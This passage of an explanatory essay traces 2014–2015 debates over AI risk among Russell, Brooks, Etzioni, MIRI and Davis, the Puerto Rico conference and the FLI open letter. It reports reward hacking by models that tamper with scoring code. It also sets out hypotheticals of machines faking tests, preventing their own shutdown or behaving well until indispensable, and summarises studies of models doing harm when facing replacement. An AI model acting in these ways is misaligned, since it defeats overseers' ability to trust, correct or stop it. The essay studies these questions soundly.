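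Russell wanted the field to change its own goal, from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this to nuclear fusion, where containment is part of the research. He did not want governments to regulate basic research, because he thought such regulation was neither feasible nor well aimed. He also expected that even relatively unintelligent systems would need some form of value alignment to work among people. This point is the hardest in his reply for Brooks to dismiss, because it does not depend on when general intelligence arrives.

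### A car that minimizes travel time

In the mathematical part of his reply, Russell warned that a system whose objective depends on only *k* of *n* variables will often push the others to extremes. GiveWell later quoted this warning. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, explained it with one of Russell's examples in a talk published by the Future of Life Institute. If a self-driving car's only instruction is to get from A to B as quickly as possible, its passengers will arrive covered in vomit, with police helicopters in pursuit. Adding the speed limit would not help much, because the car would still accelerate and brake as hard as it could.

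Some invented figures show why. The car must cover 2,000 meters of straight road, starting and ending at a standstill. It accelerates at a constant rate *a* to a top speed *v*, holds that speed, and then brakes at the same rate. Speeding up and braking take *v*/*a* seconds each and together cover *v*²/*a* meters. The car covers the rest at speed *v*, so the whole trip takes 2,000/*v* + *v*/*a* seconds. The car can reach 60 meters per second (216 km/h), and its tires allow an acceleration of 10 meters per second squared, roughly that of gravity. The speed limit is 20 meters per second (72 km/h), and passengers are comfortable with an acceleration of about 2 meters per second squared.

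| Instruction | Top speed (m/s) | Acceleration and braking (m/s²) | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive as a considerate person would | 20 | 2 | 110 |
| Minimize travel time | 60 | 10 | 39 |
| Minimize travel time within the speed limit | 20 | 10 | 102 |

There are three variables (travel time, top speed and acceleration), and the objective depends only on travel time, so *n* is 3 and *k* is 1. Harder acceleration always shortens the trip, so the objective favors the maximum. With top speed at the limit, raising acceleration from 2 to 10 saves eight seconds. Going from 9 to 10 saves only about two tenths of a second, but the car still does it because the objective doesn't include comfort.

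The word "often" in Russell's statement matters because a variable goes to an extreme only if changing it helps with the objective. The color of the seats has no effect on travel time, so optimizing travel time would not change it. Trouble arises when something people care about is physically linked to what is being optimized, as comfort is to speed.

The designer can repair the objective by adding a penalty for discomfort. If each unit of acceleration counts as five extra seconds, the total to be minimized within the speed limit is 100 + 20/*a* + 5*a*. This is 125 when *a* is 1, 120 when *a* is 2 and 152 when *a* is 10. The minimum is at 2, where the passengers are comfortable. Inverse reinforcement learning might estimate the five-second penalty from how people drive, much as a machine could infer the commuter's dislike of busy junctions.

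But the designer made this repair because she already knew that acceleration mattered. If giving a cyclist more room would delay the car by a tenth of a second and the objective does not account for cyclists, the car will pass within centimeters. Russell compared the result to King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

An engineer would notice the sick passengers on the first test drive and correct the objective, so the example shows bad specification but not catastrophe. To explain how bad specification could lead to catastrophe, Russell needs his second point, about self-preservation. A car never reaches B if someone switches it off, so a car that could plan well enough to foresee this would score better by preventing it. The engineer could then no longer count on a second attempt, although no car in 2014 could do any of this.

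### MIRI's reply on volition

In its January 2015 reply to Brooks, MIRI also answered the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed Bostrom's book. Searle put the claim about volition in its strongest form, arguing that a computer is not conscious, so it has no beliefs, desires or motives and cannot set out to destroy anyone. He also denied that IBM's Deep Blue had literally played chess when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of playing.

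MIRI accepted the description of Deep Blue but argued that it made no difference. Someone trapped on a giant chessboard, about to be crushed by a robotic knight under Deep Blue's control, would care which outcomes the program tends to bring about and how well it does so, not whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player. Bostrom was worried about something like Deep Blue that can rearrange objects in the world as skillfully as Deep Blue arranges pieces on a board. MIRI pointed out that his argument does not require such a machine to be any more conscious than Deep Blue.

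MIRI could also point to a real case. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The code efficiently did what its programmers had written, not what they had intended. The case shows that software without a will can do great damage before people react, although people did stop it, and it had no way to prevent them.

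Brooks and Searle may be right that computers want nothing, but as Russell and MIRI argue, a badly specified objective can cause harm either way, so machines without wants still need alignment. Brooks's essay is a good reply to newspaper stories about hateful robots, though Russell and MIRI did not believe those stories either.

### What the replies left standing

MIRI largely agreed with Brooks about progress in narrow AI but disagreed about what followed from it. It called his point about computing power "entirely correct" and said that nobody was asking whether Roombas and chatbots could take over the world. Brooks had cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts predicted no better than anyone else. He concluded that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, then told everyone in the next paragraph to relax because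 it was far away. Sotala replied that the study supported less confidence both that it was near and that it was far away. MIRI added that someone in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that airplanes would exist within 60 years, but could not have known that they were centuries away.

This objection shows that Brooks was wrong to be confident in "centuries," but not that his view of the technology was wrong. He had given specific reasons to think that AI still lacked several parts of general intelligence, and neither Russell nor MIRI explained how anyone would supply them. Whether a distant danger deserves work now is a separate question, which Andrew Ng made famous a few months later.

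Etzioni's claim about autonomy went almost unanswered. MIRI's reply does not mention him, and Russell was writing for Edge. Russell's second point assumes a system that chooses and carries out actions, which Etzioni said engineers need not build. Russell had made a similar distinction when he told GiveWell that a superintelligent theorem-prover would carry fewer risks than an agent. The closest MIRI came to an answer was its prediction that AI would probably become more autonomous because there is money in making it more powerful and more general. If so, companies could still choose not to build autonomous systems, but they would have strong reasons to build them.

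"Autonomy" can also mean either that a machine chooses its own ends or that it chooses the means to an end someone else has given it. Etzioni's calculator comparison addresses the first sense, whereas Russell's argument depends only on the second. Etzioni knew the second problem well. In 1994, he and Dan Weld had described a software agent that deleted irreplaceable files when told to free disk space.

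### The tool argument in 2026

Etzioni's argument left open whether engineers would build AI that acts on its own, and they have since done so. In 2026, an AI agent is typically a language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text) running in a loop. The model outputs a proposed action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Etzioni co-founded Vercept, a company whose agent reads a person's screen, finds the buttons and does the task.

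He still makes this argument. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* (2026), he rejects the idea that agents are a new digital species and calls them "power tools, but still tools working on our behalf". His complaints are mostly about reliability and security, problems that can arise without an agent having a will. An agent may save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. Agents that read text from strangers can also mistake it for instructions, which attackers can exploit.

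Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes more worrying recent incidents in which agents acted "autonomously and maliciously", though harmful behavior alone does not establish malice. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, according to Axios, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

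Brooks's claim about narrow progress has held up less well than his claim about volition. A single language model can now write programs, answer questions on most subjects and operate other software. His contrast between labeling cats and understanding the world gave little reason to expect such breadth. He remains unimpressed by the underlying technology, and writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that a language model gives something that sounds like an answer, which is different from an accurate one. He does count coding assistants as real progress in a narrow field.

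Yet Brooks also thinks that nobody should release these models as they come out of training. He predicts that over the decade to 2036 developers will surround them with mechanisms "to keep them boxed in", most of them not yet invented. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he stands by his prediction that before 2050 no robot will have any real idea of its own existence, or understand, as a six-year-old does, that humans exist. He therefore expects people to need ways of containing these models long before the models have anything he would call a will.

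## Ernest Davis's review of Superintelligence: could a machine simply be taught ethics?

Brooks and Etzioni doubted that machines would have a will of their own. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who studies how to give machines common sense, instead could not see why a superintelligent machine, if someone built one, would be especially hard to make behave decently. Davis (2014) made this argument in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed in March 2015. He called the book's opening chapters, on the routes to superintelligence, the best survey of the subject he had seen. He found serious flaws in the rest, which covers the dangers and what to do about them.

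### Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals, so a machine that surpassed people might gain similar power over humans. Davis pointed out that a much larger increase in brain size had come before humans and had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. He also thought that making a machine faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do the same things given longer.

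MIRI replied in February 2015 with Rob Bensinger's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. Bensinger complained that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims, since Bostrom never said that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent. On speed, Bensinger replied that the ability to save time was exactly what worried Bostrom, who had noted that a machine could in principle run at least a million times faster than a brain. At that speed, a machine could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

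But research also involves waiting. Suppose a project needs ten years of thinking and ten years of building equipment and running experiments. Thinking a million times faster cuts the first part to about five minutes, but the project still takes ten years. Bensinger accepted this in a footnote, citing a discovery that first requires a massive particle accelerator. Davis's objection is weak for work that is nearly all thinking, such as designing software, and stronger for work that depends on the physical world.

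Both men also used time travel as an example. Bensinger imagined sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and thought this person could become dominant. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an August 2019 interview, Davis imagined a modern genius in a Neolithic village and observed that the villagers could simply kill him. Davis's traveler has only what is in his head, without the equipment that Bensinger's brings. A new machine would be more like Davis's traveler until people gave it money, tools or access to other computers, which companies have good commercial reasons to do.

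The argument about power affects the argument about ethics, because if a machine gains power slowly, people have time to notice that they gave it a bad rule and replace it.

### A rule based on the admirable dead

Davis thought Bostrom's point about having to define moral terms in memory addresses sounded like the 1960s arguments that a machine could never be intelligent because it only manipulates registers. Bostrom also used the complexity of computer vision to show how hard the task was, although his own scenario assumes researchers will solve computer vision.

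Davis considered an understanding of ordinary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine needs this understanding to follow a story. It also needs it to manipulate people, as Bostrom feared a superintelligence would, because someone who seems completely amoral is bad at winning others over. The dispute centers on Davis's next claim, that if a machine can understand human morality, it is hard to see why getting the machine to follow it would be technically difficult.

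Davis suggested choosing a group of admirable people who have died, whom the machine would know from their biographies, and instructing it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." They must be dead because a machine might manipulate the preferences of the living. Davis thought the rule was fairly well grounded, easy to explain, and similar to one way in which people acquire a moral sense. He meant it as a minimum standard to stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving people, not as a guide to everyday decisions or a contribution to moral philosophy. He admitted that nobody could use it until machines understood a great deal more, but said the same was true of all Bostrom's solutions.

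The rule works like the constraints in Weld and Etzioni's software agent, but it replaces the list of forbidden conditions with a prediction of what certain people would condemn. It can therefore cover cases nobody thought of, but its quality depends on how accurate the prediction is and which people are chosen. For instance, many respected figures of 1700 accepted slavery, so a panel drawn from them might not forbid it.

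*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an early reply on a forum for effective altruists, calls the rule a reasonable addition to the debate but not a solution. Nobody knows what wise people who are now dead would have thought of microscopic robots that give wild animals morphine to relieve their suffering. A machine that obeyed the rule might also build a second machine with slightly weaker safeguards, which most people might consider foolish but not immoral. The panel could also consist of living people, since what they thought in 2015 is just as fixed.

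Davis strongly preferred a fixed moral standard. Bostrom hoped a superintelligence might work out a better morality than ours, but Davis thought this unnecessary and very dangerous, because the machine might conclude that humanity deserved to be replaced. He said he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself.

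### Knowing what people condemn

MIRI's main reply was that a machine could understand human morality "without thereby becoming moral", just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them. This reply applies the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be.

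To illustrate the reply's point, suppose a machine runs a paperclip factory and Davis's panel has ten members. The machine has read all their biographies and correctly predicts how many of them would seriously disapprove of each plan.

| Plan | Paperclips (millions) | Members who would seriously disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 1.0 | 0 |
| Add a paid night shift | 1.2 | 1 |
| Dump waste in the river | 1.4 | 8 |
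| Dump waste and fake the water tests | 1.3 | 10 |

Three machines could make these same predictions and still act differently:

- If the machine's goal is only to make paperclips, it dumps the waste. It knows that eight members would object, but this affects its choice only if their objections would cost it paperclips.
- If the machine first rejects every plan that more than half the panel would condemn, it adds the night shift. This is the machine Davis wanted.
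- Suppose the programmers wrote the rule early, before the machine could predict anyone's opinion, and told it to reject any plan that leads to a bad water test. It then dumps the waste and fakes the tests, although it knows that all ten members would be appalled.

So understanding does not determine what a machine pursues, and Davis was wrong to treat the step from one to the other as easy merely because he saw no difficulty in it. The third machine fails in the same way as the vacuum cleaner scored on collected dirt, even though it understands what people want.

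The example also shows that when Davis wrote "you then instruct the AI", he assumed that the machine already tries to do what an instruction means and ranks this one above its other goals. Any other machine would learn from the rule only that its makers want it to obey. If a machine does meet both conditions, much of the alignment problem is already solved, and the panel only supplies the content of the instruction.

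### When to install the rule

MIRI supported this point with a dilemma, using Gandhi as the admirable person. If programmers write the rule before the machine is intelligent, they must define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, and may get the definitions wrong, as the makers of the third machine did. If they wait until the machine is intelligent and ask it to work out the definitions, they need some way of knowing that its answer is honest, so they must already have made it partly trustworthy.

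Waiting could also be dangerous because, as Bostrom argued, a capable machine may resist a change of goal. In the example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would make 200,000 fewer under Davis's rule.

However, the reply does not defeat the proposal, because the second machine in the example is consistent and Bensinger gave no reason to think that nobody could build it. He called the idea of using the dead interesting and noted that Bostrom also wanted a machine to learn its values from something fixed at one time. Davis's panel could serve as the letter in Bostrom's sealed envelope. Davis and Bostrom disagreed about how hard it is to make a machine act on the letter. MIRI's argument shows that this is a separate problem, but not how difficult it is.

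Davis could answer that MIRI faces the same problem. If a machine turns the world into paperclips, engineers must have managed to give it the goal of making paperclips. He might ask why they couldn't instead give it the goal "make paperclips, but do nothing the panel would condemn". MIRI's best response is that a paperclip is easier to define in code than disapproval. That is true if programmers write goals by hand, but much less obvious if a machine learns both ideas from examples.

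He could also deny that programmers must act either too early or too late. The dilemma is serious only if machines begin to understand ethics at about the time they become too powerful to correct. If they understand it much earlier, engineers can install the rule, test it and try again.

Davis's own answer in 2019 was less convincing. He told AI Impacts that a machine with common sense would realize there was "no point in turning the world into paperclips". But there would be a point for a machine whose only goal is paperclips. He argued more convincingly that engineers need only make sure that machines understand ethics well enough to avoid doing "spectacularly foolish and evil things". He added that they don't have to solve ethics, which philosophers have failed to do in 2,000 years.

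These answers don't refute MIRI's objection to Davis's comparison of ethics with vision. A machine that sees badly does its job badly, so its developers notice and have a reason to fix it. Bad ethics need not make a machine less capable, and people agree far less about what counts as progress in ethics than in vision. Developers therefore face much less pressure in ordinary engineering to get ethics right.

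### An off switch the machine cannot reach

A reliable off switch would give engineers the second attempt they need if the rule turns out to be wrong. Davis thought one would be very easy to build, because the machine's designers could put a device inside it, out of its reach, that cuts the power on receiving a signal. He suggested a small grenade as a more dramatic option. He also wanted conventional, well-understood programs to control the power grid and nuclear weapons, with protection against sabotage by AI.

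The device stops a machine from blocking its own switch, but someone must still decide to press it. According to the forum reply, a machine could get around this by behaving well until the world depended on it too much to turn it off, or until it had built a second machine with the same goals and no switch. MIRI said that shutdown buttons would also require solving corrigibility, the problem of making a machine that does not resist correction. By 2019 Davis accepted two exceptions: a machine that would be very disruptive to turn off because it runs something like the power grid, and one that malicious people had deliberately built without a switch. The first could come about gradually and without malice.

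Despite his skepticism, Davis did not object in principle to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, though he did not expect them to affect anyone's work for the foreseeable future. Such restrictions went further than Russell wanted, since he opposed regulating basic research. Davis did, however, reject Bostrom's assumption that nearly all-powerful machines are inevitable.

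### Understanding came early

Davis was largely right about how easily machines would learn what people consider moral. Language models learn it from their training text, long before they could overpower anyone. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person, and would give its answer to anyone who asked. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. But MIRI had also said that specifying those values would be hard, and he thought it should admit that doing so had turned out to be easier. He quotes someone on MIRI's side conceding that it had not predicted such language ability so early. This weakens the dilemma about timing, because developers now have machines that understand the rule and are still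 weak enough to retrain.

Developers also now do something close to what Davis proposed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in ordinary English the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, without needing to define honesty in terms of memory addresses. Anthropic uses the document in training.

### Do models act on what they know?

Recent experiments show that a model can correctly identify what people want and still do something else. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave models programming and research tasks, and some cheated, for example by tampering with the code that scored them. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), these models can describe which behavior is undesirable and claim they would never engage in it, "but they still do it". After one such case, METR asked OpenAI's o3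 model ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On one task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it did not identify the user's intention correctly in every case.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a test made of machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, gives a rough idea of how the cases divide. In 59 percent of 681 cheating runs, the model had either identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. That figure depends on the judgment of another AI model, which classified the runs from what the cheating models had written.

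Cheating for a score might be a special case, because developers train models to get high scores. But Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found a similar gap in a task with no score. Seven models drafted research proposals under fixed constraints, such as a budget, while a simulated user kept asking for something more novel or more elaborate. The models could still restate the constraints almost perfectly. The share of runs in which a model restated them accurately but still broke or stretched at least one ranged from 8 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. These rates came from one AI judge, which classed most of the failures as stretches rather than clear violations. A second AI judge gave every model a higher rate. The study also tested constraints set by a user, not a developer's intentions.

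The gap varies widely between models, which suggests that it depends on how developers train them. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) supports this with measurements of models' internal activity. All six models tested represented what the user meant, but three did not act on it by default. In those three, an explicit instruction corrected the behavior, as Davis would have expected.

Models also differ widely in how well they follow their developers' own rules. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against the rules their makers publish. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, failed 71 percent of the strict rules that applied to it, while one Claude model failed none of its strict rules and another failed 9 percent. The main judge was a Claude model, and scores shifted noticeably with other judges. The test also measured only the models' behavior, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o had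 learned the rules it broke.

The most direct test of Davis's claim is in *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026). They trained models on documents explaining a set of written principles, on examples of good behavior, or on both. They then put each model in charge of a company's email, let it discover that it might be replaced, and gave it a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Training on both cut the rate of harmful behavior from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced it nearly as much, although in one model a large number of examples with written reasoning eventually matched the combination. As MIRI had argued, learning the principles was not enough to make the models follow them. But it made the rest of the training far more effective, which is closer to Davis's view than MIRI's reply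 would suggest.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also looked for a model that could recite its constitution without following it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they found instead that models that remembered the document better also behaved better in a test that tempted them to commit blackmail. Examples of good behavior helped much more when they included the reasons for it. But a later stage of training improved the models' recall without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent cheating of the kind METR found, and they say their tests cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not try.

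In 2019 Davis named two discoveries that would change his mind. One was startling progress in machine understanding, such as a program that could read a simple story and answer questions about it. Language models now do this routinely. The other was evidence that some types of AI system inherently turn toward purposes of their own, which he thought wildly unlikely. METR's cheating models aren't evidence of this, since they were pursuing the kind of high score that training had rewarded. METR considered the cheating itself fairly harmless and was more worried that training a model not to cheat might teach it to cheat in ways nobody can detect.

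## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter of January 2015

Brooks, Etzioni and Davis had each responded separately to the warnings about AI. In January 2015, advocates of alignment research brought supporters and doubters together for a weekend conference in Puerto Rico, then published a four-paragraph open letter for the whole field to sign. Many of AI's best-known researchers signed it, including Etzioni, who had published an article against the fear of AI a month earlier.

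### A weekend without reporters

FLI held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. It invited no reporters and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. It called these Chatham House rules, after a convention that lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting without revealing who said it. According to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a forum post from that month, FLI did not make the conference public until it was over. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put attendance at roughly 70 and reported that FLI had been planning the meeting for at least six months.

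Secrecy made sense because, as Karnofsky had gathered, many researchers avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious. It also means that outsiders cannot tell whether anyone changed their mind at the conference. Many speakers posted their slides, but FLI published no account of the discussions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven scientific organizers, nine of whom worked in AI. The nine included Russell and Norvig; Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel; Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI; and the three founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought a year earlier. The other two organizers were Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute. Neither Bostrom nor anyone from MIRI was on the committee, though Bostrom and several MIRI researchers attended. Jaan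 Tallinn, the Skype programmer, helped pay for the event.

The program consisted of five three-hour sessions, with free afternoons for discussion on the beach.

| Session | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning | Overview of law, economics and the future of AI | Ryan Calo, Erik Brynjolfsson, Richard Sutton, Stuart Russell |
| Saturday afternoon | Gaining AI's economic benefits while limiting harm to workers | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
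| Sunday morning | How and when people might create human-level AI | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
| Sunday afternoon | "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Monday morning | Law and ethics for autonomous systems | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck |

The intelligence explosion took up three of the conference's fifteen hours. The organizers asked Sunday morning's speakers to leave questions about ethics, and about whether machines would have goals, until the afternoon, so researchers could discuss when human-level AI might arrive without taking a position on whether it would be dangerous. In the afternoon Bostrom shared the stage with Selman, who was far less worried about superintelligence. The panelists included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Vernor Vinge,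 a novelist and computer scientist who had predicted in 1993 that superhuman AI would end the human era.

Monday's session started with liability. The organizers joked that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, carmakers would receive 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The session also covered crime and how to make autonomous systems "do what we want." Dietterich, who had told GiveWell that AI researchers should not assess the dangers alone, sat on the panel with a law professor and Google's general counsel.

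### What the letter contains

FLI released the letter on Sunday, January 11. Galef (2015) announced it in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, summarizing its argument that rapid progress had made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable.

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* opens with the field's successes, such as speech recognition and machine translation. Once a technique is good enough to sell, even a small improvement can be worth large sums, which attracts investment and leads to further improvements. The signers observe that AI researchers have mostly studied techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", which work equally well for any goal. They recommend more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."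 They add that this research would involve economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science, and could start at once.

The letter does not mention superintelligence, an intelligence explosion, extinction or human values, and it does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "safety". The closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "avoiding potential pitfalls", which the signers do not explain. They do not propose slowing or regulating research, and they make no promises about their own work.

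Some of the letter's signatories had earlier written much more bluntly. In a newspaper article the year before, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes the article and notes that all four also signed the letter.

The clause about doing "what we want" is broad enough to cover both the textbook's vacuum cleaner and Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. A researcher who cared about the first and thought the second absurd could sign without contradiction. The attached priorities document discusses superintelligence, but the letter presents the document's contents as examples of useful research, so signers did not have to agree with every example.

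### Who signed, and how many

The early signers included people from nearly every part of the field's leadership.

| Standing in January 2015 | Signers |
|---|---|
| Current presidents of AAAI and IJCAI | Tom Dietterich, Francesca Rossi |
| Former presidents of AAAI | Eric Horvitz, Tom Mitchell, Alan Mackworth |
| Authors of the standard textbook | Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig |
| Founders of AI companies | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind); Dileep George and Scott Phoenix (Vicarious) |
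| Pioneers of deep learning | Yann LeCun (Facebook), Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto and Google), Yoshua Bengio (Montreal) |
| Journal editors | Moshe Vardi (*Communications of the ACM*), Dan Roth (*Journal of AI Research*) |
| Already working on superintelligence | Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares |

At least three early signers had already expressed doubts: Mitchell and Dietterich in their GiveWell interviews, and Etzioni in his December article. Dan Weld, Etzioni's co-author in 1994, also signed.

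Etzioni, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio do not appear among the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Their signatures on the open letter are therefore evidence that they endorsed a short text, not that three days of discussion had persuaded them.

The number of signers grew quickly. On the day of release, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which had helped organize the conference, counted over 70 in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) and described them all as AI scientists or AI safety researchers. A day later, The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) reported more than 150. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AAAI's magazine printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue, and in September 2026 the counter on FLI's website showed 11,251.

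Anyone could sign the letter online, so most of the later signers were probably not AI researchers. The editor's note to *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* in *AI Magazine* mentions many AAAI Fellows, an honor for senior researchers, but also artists, filmmakers, journalists, health-care professionals and futurists. The magazine printed only the earliest names, a little over 100 of the 7,000. Those names are more useful as evidence about the field than the total, which mainly shows that the letter was popular.

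FLI's website now dates the letter to October 28, 2015, but newspapers were already quoting it in January. FLI's account of the January conference is dated October 12, so both dates probably record when someone posted the material on the site.

### How signers explained themselves

Selman had contributed to both the letter and the priorities document. He told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm public hysteria about AI while drawing attention to nearer problems. He was concerned about programs that malfunction or go too far, such as a mortgage company's system that searches an applicant's data so deeply that it breaks privacy law. People often give such systems fairly high-level goals, he said, so it is reasonable to study how to stop the systems from reaching those goals in dramatically unexpected ways. He was describing value specification, though not by that name, in software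 that a bank could have bought in 2015. Superintelligence, by contrast, was "not that big of a worry for us", and Selman thought "a few people" could study it, much as theoretical physicists calculate the effects of an unlikely cosmic disaster.

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, gave the magazine a reason that had more to do with reputation, saying FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. Russell had told GiveWell that researchers heard talk of risk as an attack on their field. A letter that presented safety as part of good research let them answer the public's questions without accepting the accusation.

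Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor and early signer, wrote in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* that AI that could threaten society's future was likely another 30 or 40 years away, though he admitted that researchers had been giving that same estimate for 30 or 40 years. He thought autonomous weapons and job losses needed attention sooner. Horvitz was more optimistic. The Week's *Bill Gates* quotes him on the fear that people will lose control of some kinds of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected researchers to be careful about how they put systems to use, which is a reason both to support safety research and to feel relaxed about the outcome.

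The conference's Cambridge organizers did connect the letter to human-level AI. In an account on the website of CRASSH, a humanities research center at the university, they wrote that such machines were luckily still decades or possibly centuries away, "but we need that time". Brooks had made a similar forecast two months earlier and told people to relax. The two sides differed in how long they expected it to take to make powerful machines controllable, though neither gave an estimate. If the danger is 60 years away and the research takes 50 years, there are only ten years to spare, but if the research takes five, almost everyone can wait.

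Musk said he signed because "AI safety is important", according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign to ban autonomous weapons. Within days he gave FLI $10 million for research. Cecilia Tilli, an Oxford researcher who had attended the conference, described the letter in Slate as a request to change the field's research priorities. Musk and Tilli both took the letter as a call for new work, while Selman saw it partly as a correction to newspaper coverage.

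### From "potential pitfalls" to doom

The press remained alarmed after the letter appeared. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), on the technology site CNET, began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", although it placed this decades in the future. Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* attributed to the scientists a warning that the letter does not contain. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* referred to mechanized "Horsemen of the Apocalypse".

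The BBC headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was wrong, because the signers had made no pledge and wanted more research. The story itself was better. It mentioned unemployment and the need to limit the damage if an AI system in charge of infrastructure broke down, but it ended with Hawking's December statement that AI could end the human race. Some coverage was sober throughout. For example, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) described a call for attention to safety and ethics.

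Journalists had some grounds for reading more into the letter than it contained. It came from an organization founded to reduce threats to humanity's existence, and its most famous signers, Hawking and Musk, had spent the autumn warning about such threats. The letter's bland wording attracted more researchers, but it never explained what the pitfalls were, so reporters relied on what Hawking and Musk had already said.

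Popular Science accused the BBC and CNET of misleading their readers and said that neither had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. After Musk announced his donation and spoke of outcomes from which civilization might not recover, the magazine added a correction saying it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence. Selman's account of the letter's purpose appears to have been sincere, but it did not describe what all the letter's backers wanted.

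Some signers worried more about the coverage than about the machines. Bengio told Popular Science that people in his field were concerned about fear-mongering, which could confuse the public and drive away students and investors (*Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, March 2015). He also feared that someone who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers. George, whose company Vicarious had two founders among the signers, said the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence.

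### The people who did not sign

No prominent researcher seems to have published a reason for refusing to sign. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, came closest to a public objection. He complained about the "harrowing headlines" the letter had set off, and wrote that the day when machines enslave humanity would likely never arrive (Littman, 2015). He was arguing against the headlines, since the letter contains no such prediction.

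The names that *AI Magazine* printed do not include Brooks, Davis or Ng. They also omit Sutton, McAfee and the economist Robin Hanson, who all went to Puerto Rico. Any of the six may have declined, signed later or not bothered. The lack of stated refusals is also weak evidence of agreement, because a researcher who thought the letter pointless had little to gain by explaining why, and refusing to sign a letter that asks for AI to be beneficial would have been awkward to defend in public.

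### What a signature can show

A signature is evidence of a belief only if people who lack that belief would be less likely to sign. To see how much the letter's wording matters, suppose that 20 of 100 researchers consider superintelligence a serious danger and 80 do not.

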